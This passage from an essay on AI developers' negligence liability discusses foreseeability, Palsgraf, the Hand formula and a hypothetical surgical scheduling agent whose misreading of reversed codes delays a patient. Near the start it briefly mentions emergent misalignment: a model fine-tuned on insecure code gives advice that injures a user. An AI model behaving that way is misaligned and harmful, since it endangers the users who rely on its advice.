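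The two approaches differ most when no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Suppose a company had fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024, and the model had then given a user advice that led to an injury. Under Rane's approach, the company would have a fairly good excuse, since researchers surveyed before emergent misalignment became public did not expect it. A company that did the same in 2026 would have no excuse. Under Abungu's approach, both companies owed the user a duty of care, and the date would matter only when a jury considered whether they had been careful enough. Rane's approach more closely reflects what developers can know, but Abungu's is more useful for deciding who should pay for harm that developers could not have predicted.

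### A death on the waiting list

In American negligence law, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and that the breach was closely enough connected to the injury, which lawyers call proximate cause. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury usually decides the other two questions. Foreseeability can matter to all three.

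A famous case from 1928 shows how judges can disagree about the stage at which foreseeability matters. A guard on the Long Island Rail Road accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. A dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether the injury was too remote. According to Abungu, state courts still disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine duty. Some have removed it from that question altogether, while others examine it in great detail.

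The difference could decide a case that Abungu imagines. A hospital's AI agent for scheduling operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose, for example, that the heart department had reversed its urgency codes a week earlier, making 1 the most urgent instead of the least, and the agent kept reading them the old way. The family sues the developer.

One court asks whether a reasonable developer could have foreseen the exact sequence, in which this department reversed its codes and the agent did not notice. The developer says no, and is probably telling the truth. The judge finds that the developer owed no duty and dismisses the case, so no jury hears how the developer tested its product.

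Another court looks at the kind of harm and asks whether a fault in a system that schedules surgery could injure a patient by making them wait too long. It clearly could, so the developer owed a duty, and the case goes to a jury.

The developer may still win. To decide whether it was careful enough, the jury considers how likely an injury was, how serious it would be and what precautions were available. In a well-known judgment from 1947, United States v. Carroll Towing, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A defendant is careless if

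B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that in the developer's own tests, the system wrongly delayed four urgent patients in 10,000 bookings. The hospital makes 5,000 bookings a year, so it can expect about two such delays a year. If one delay in ten is fatal and the court values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is 2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. Having a nurse confirm every decision to move an urgent patient down the list might cost $50,000. On these figures, the developer was careless to leave out that step. It had no idea that anyone would reverse the codes, but a rough forecast of the error rate was enough to show that the step was worth its cost.

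If the developer had included the nurse's confirmation and the hospital had switched it off, the jury might well blame the hospital instead.

The jury must also consider proximate cause, usually by asking whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A death caused by delay clearly meets that test. If the patient's brother had crashed his car on the way to the hospital to complain, the developer would have a much better defence against a claim for his injuries.

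When a highly autonomous agent injures someone, Abungu wants courts that now examine duty in detail to ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. That covers almost every injury involving an agent, so foreseeability would rule out almost no claims when courts decide duty. He accepts this because the developer can still argue about the details to a jury.

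Two other scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, have objected to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for an unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that liability could still encourage general precautions. The hospital case supports him, because the nurse would have caught the reversed codes even if no one had foreseen them.

A developer's public statements may also matter in such a case. If its chief executive has said that nobody fully understands what AI will do, its lawyers will find it harder to persuade a court that the company never imagined an accident.

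### What the common claims get right

Most of these claims contain some truth, and they become more accurate once the speaker says which forecast is in question.

| Common claim | What it runs together | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Even its makers can't predict what AI will do." | Single answers, rates of known behaviour, and behaviour nobody has thought of | Developers often can't foresee one answer to a new question. They can forecast many rates in ordinary chat roughly, but have less evidence for agents, and may miss behaviour they haven't thought to look for. |
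| "It gives different answers to the same question, so nobody can predict it." | Chance in one answer and ignorance of the odds | Repeating the question shows how often each answer occurs. Providers can also make answers repeatable, at some cost in speed. |
| "Nobody understands how AI works, so nobody can predict or control it." | Explanation, prediction and control | Poor understanding makes behaviour in new situations hard to forecast. Tests can still measure familiar behaviour, and limits on access can prevent some harm that nobody foresaw. |
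| "AI keeps learning, so its behaviour changes in ways nobody can foresee." | Learning in use, updates, gaps in training data and sensitivity to wording | Most language models are frozen between releases. They can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the company can change them or the software around them. |
| "AI is deterministic, so its output is predictable." | Having a definite cause and being known in advance | People's choices help to explain every output. Developers usually still have to run the system to learn what the output is, and they don't have most future inputs. |
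| "Nobody could have foreseen this accident." | The exact sequence of events and the kind of harm | This is often true of the sequence and much less often of the kind of harm. A developer can take precautions against a kind of harm without foreseeing the sequence. |
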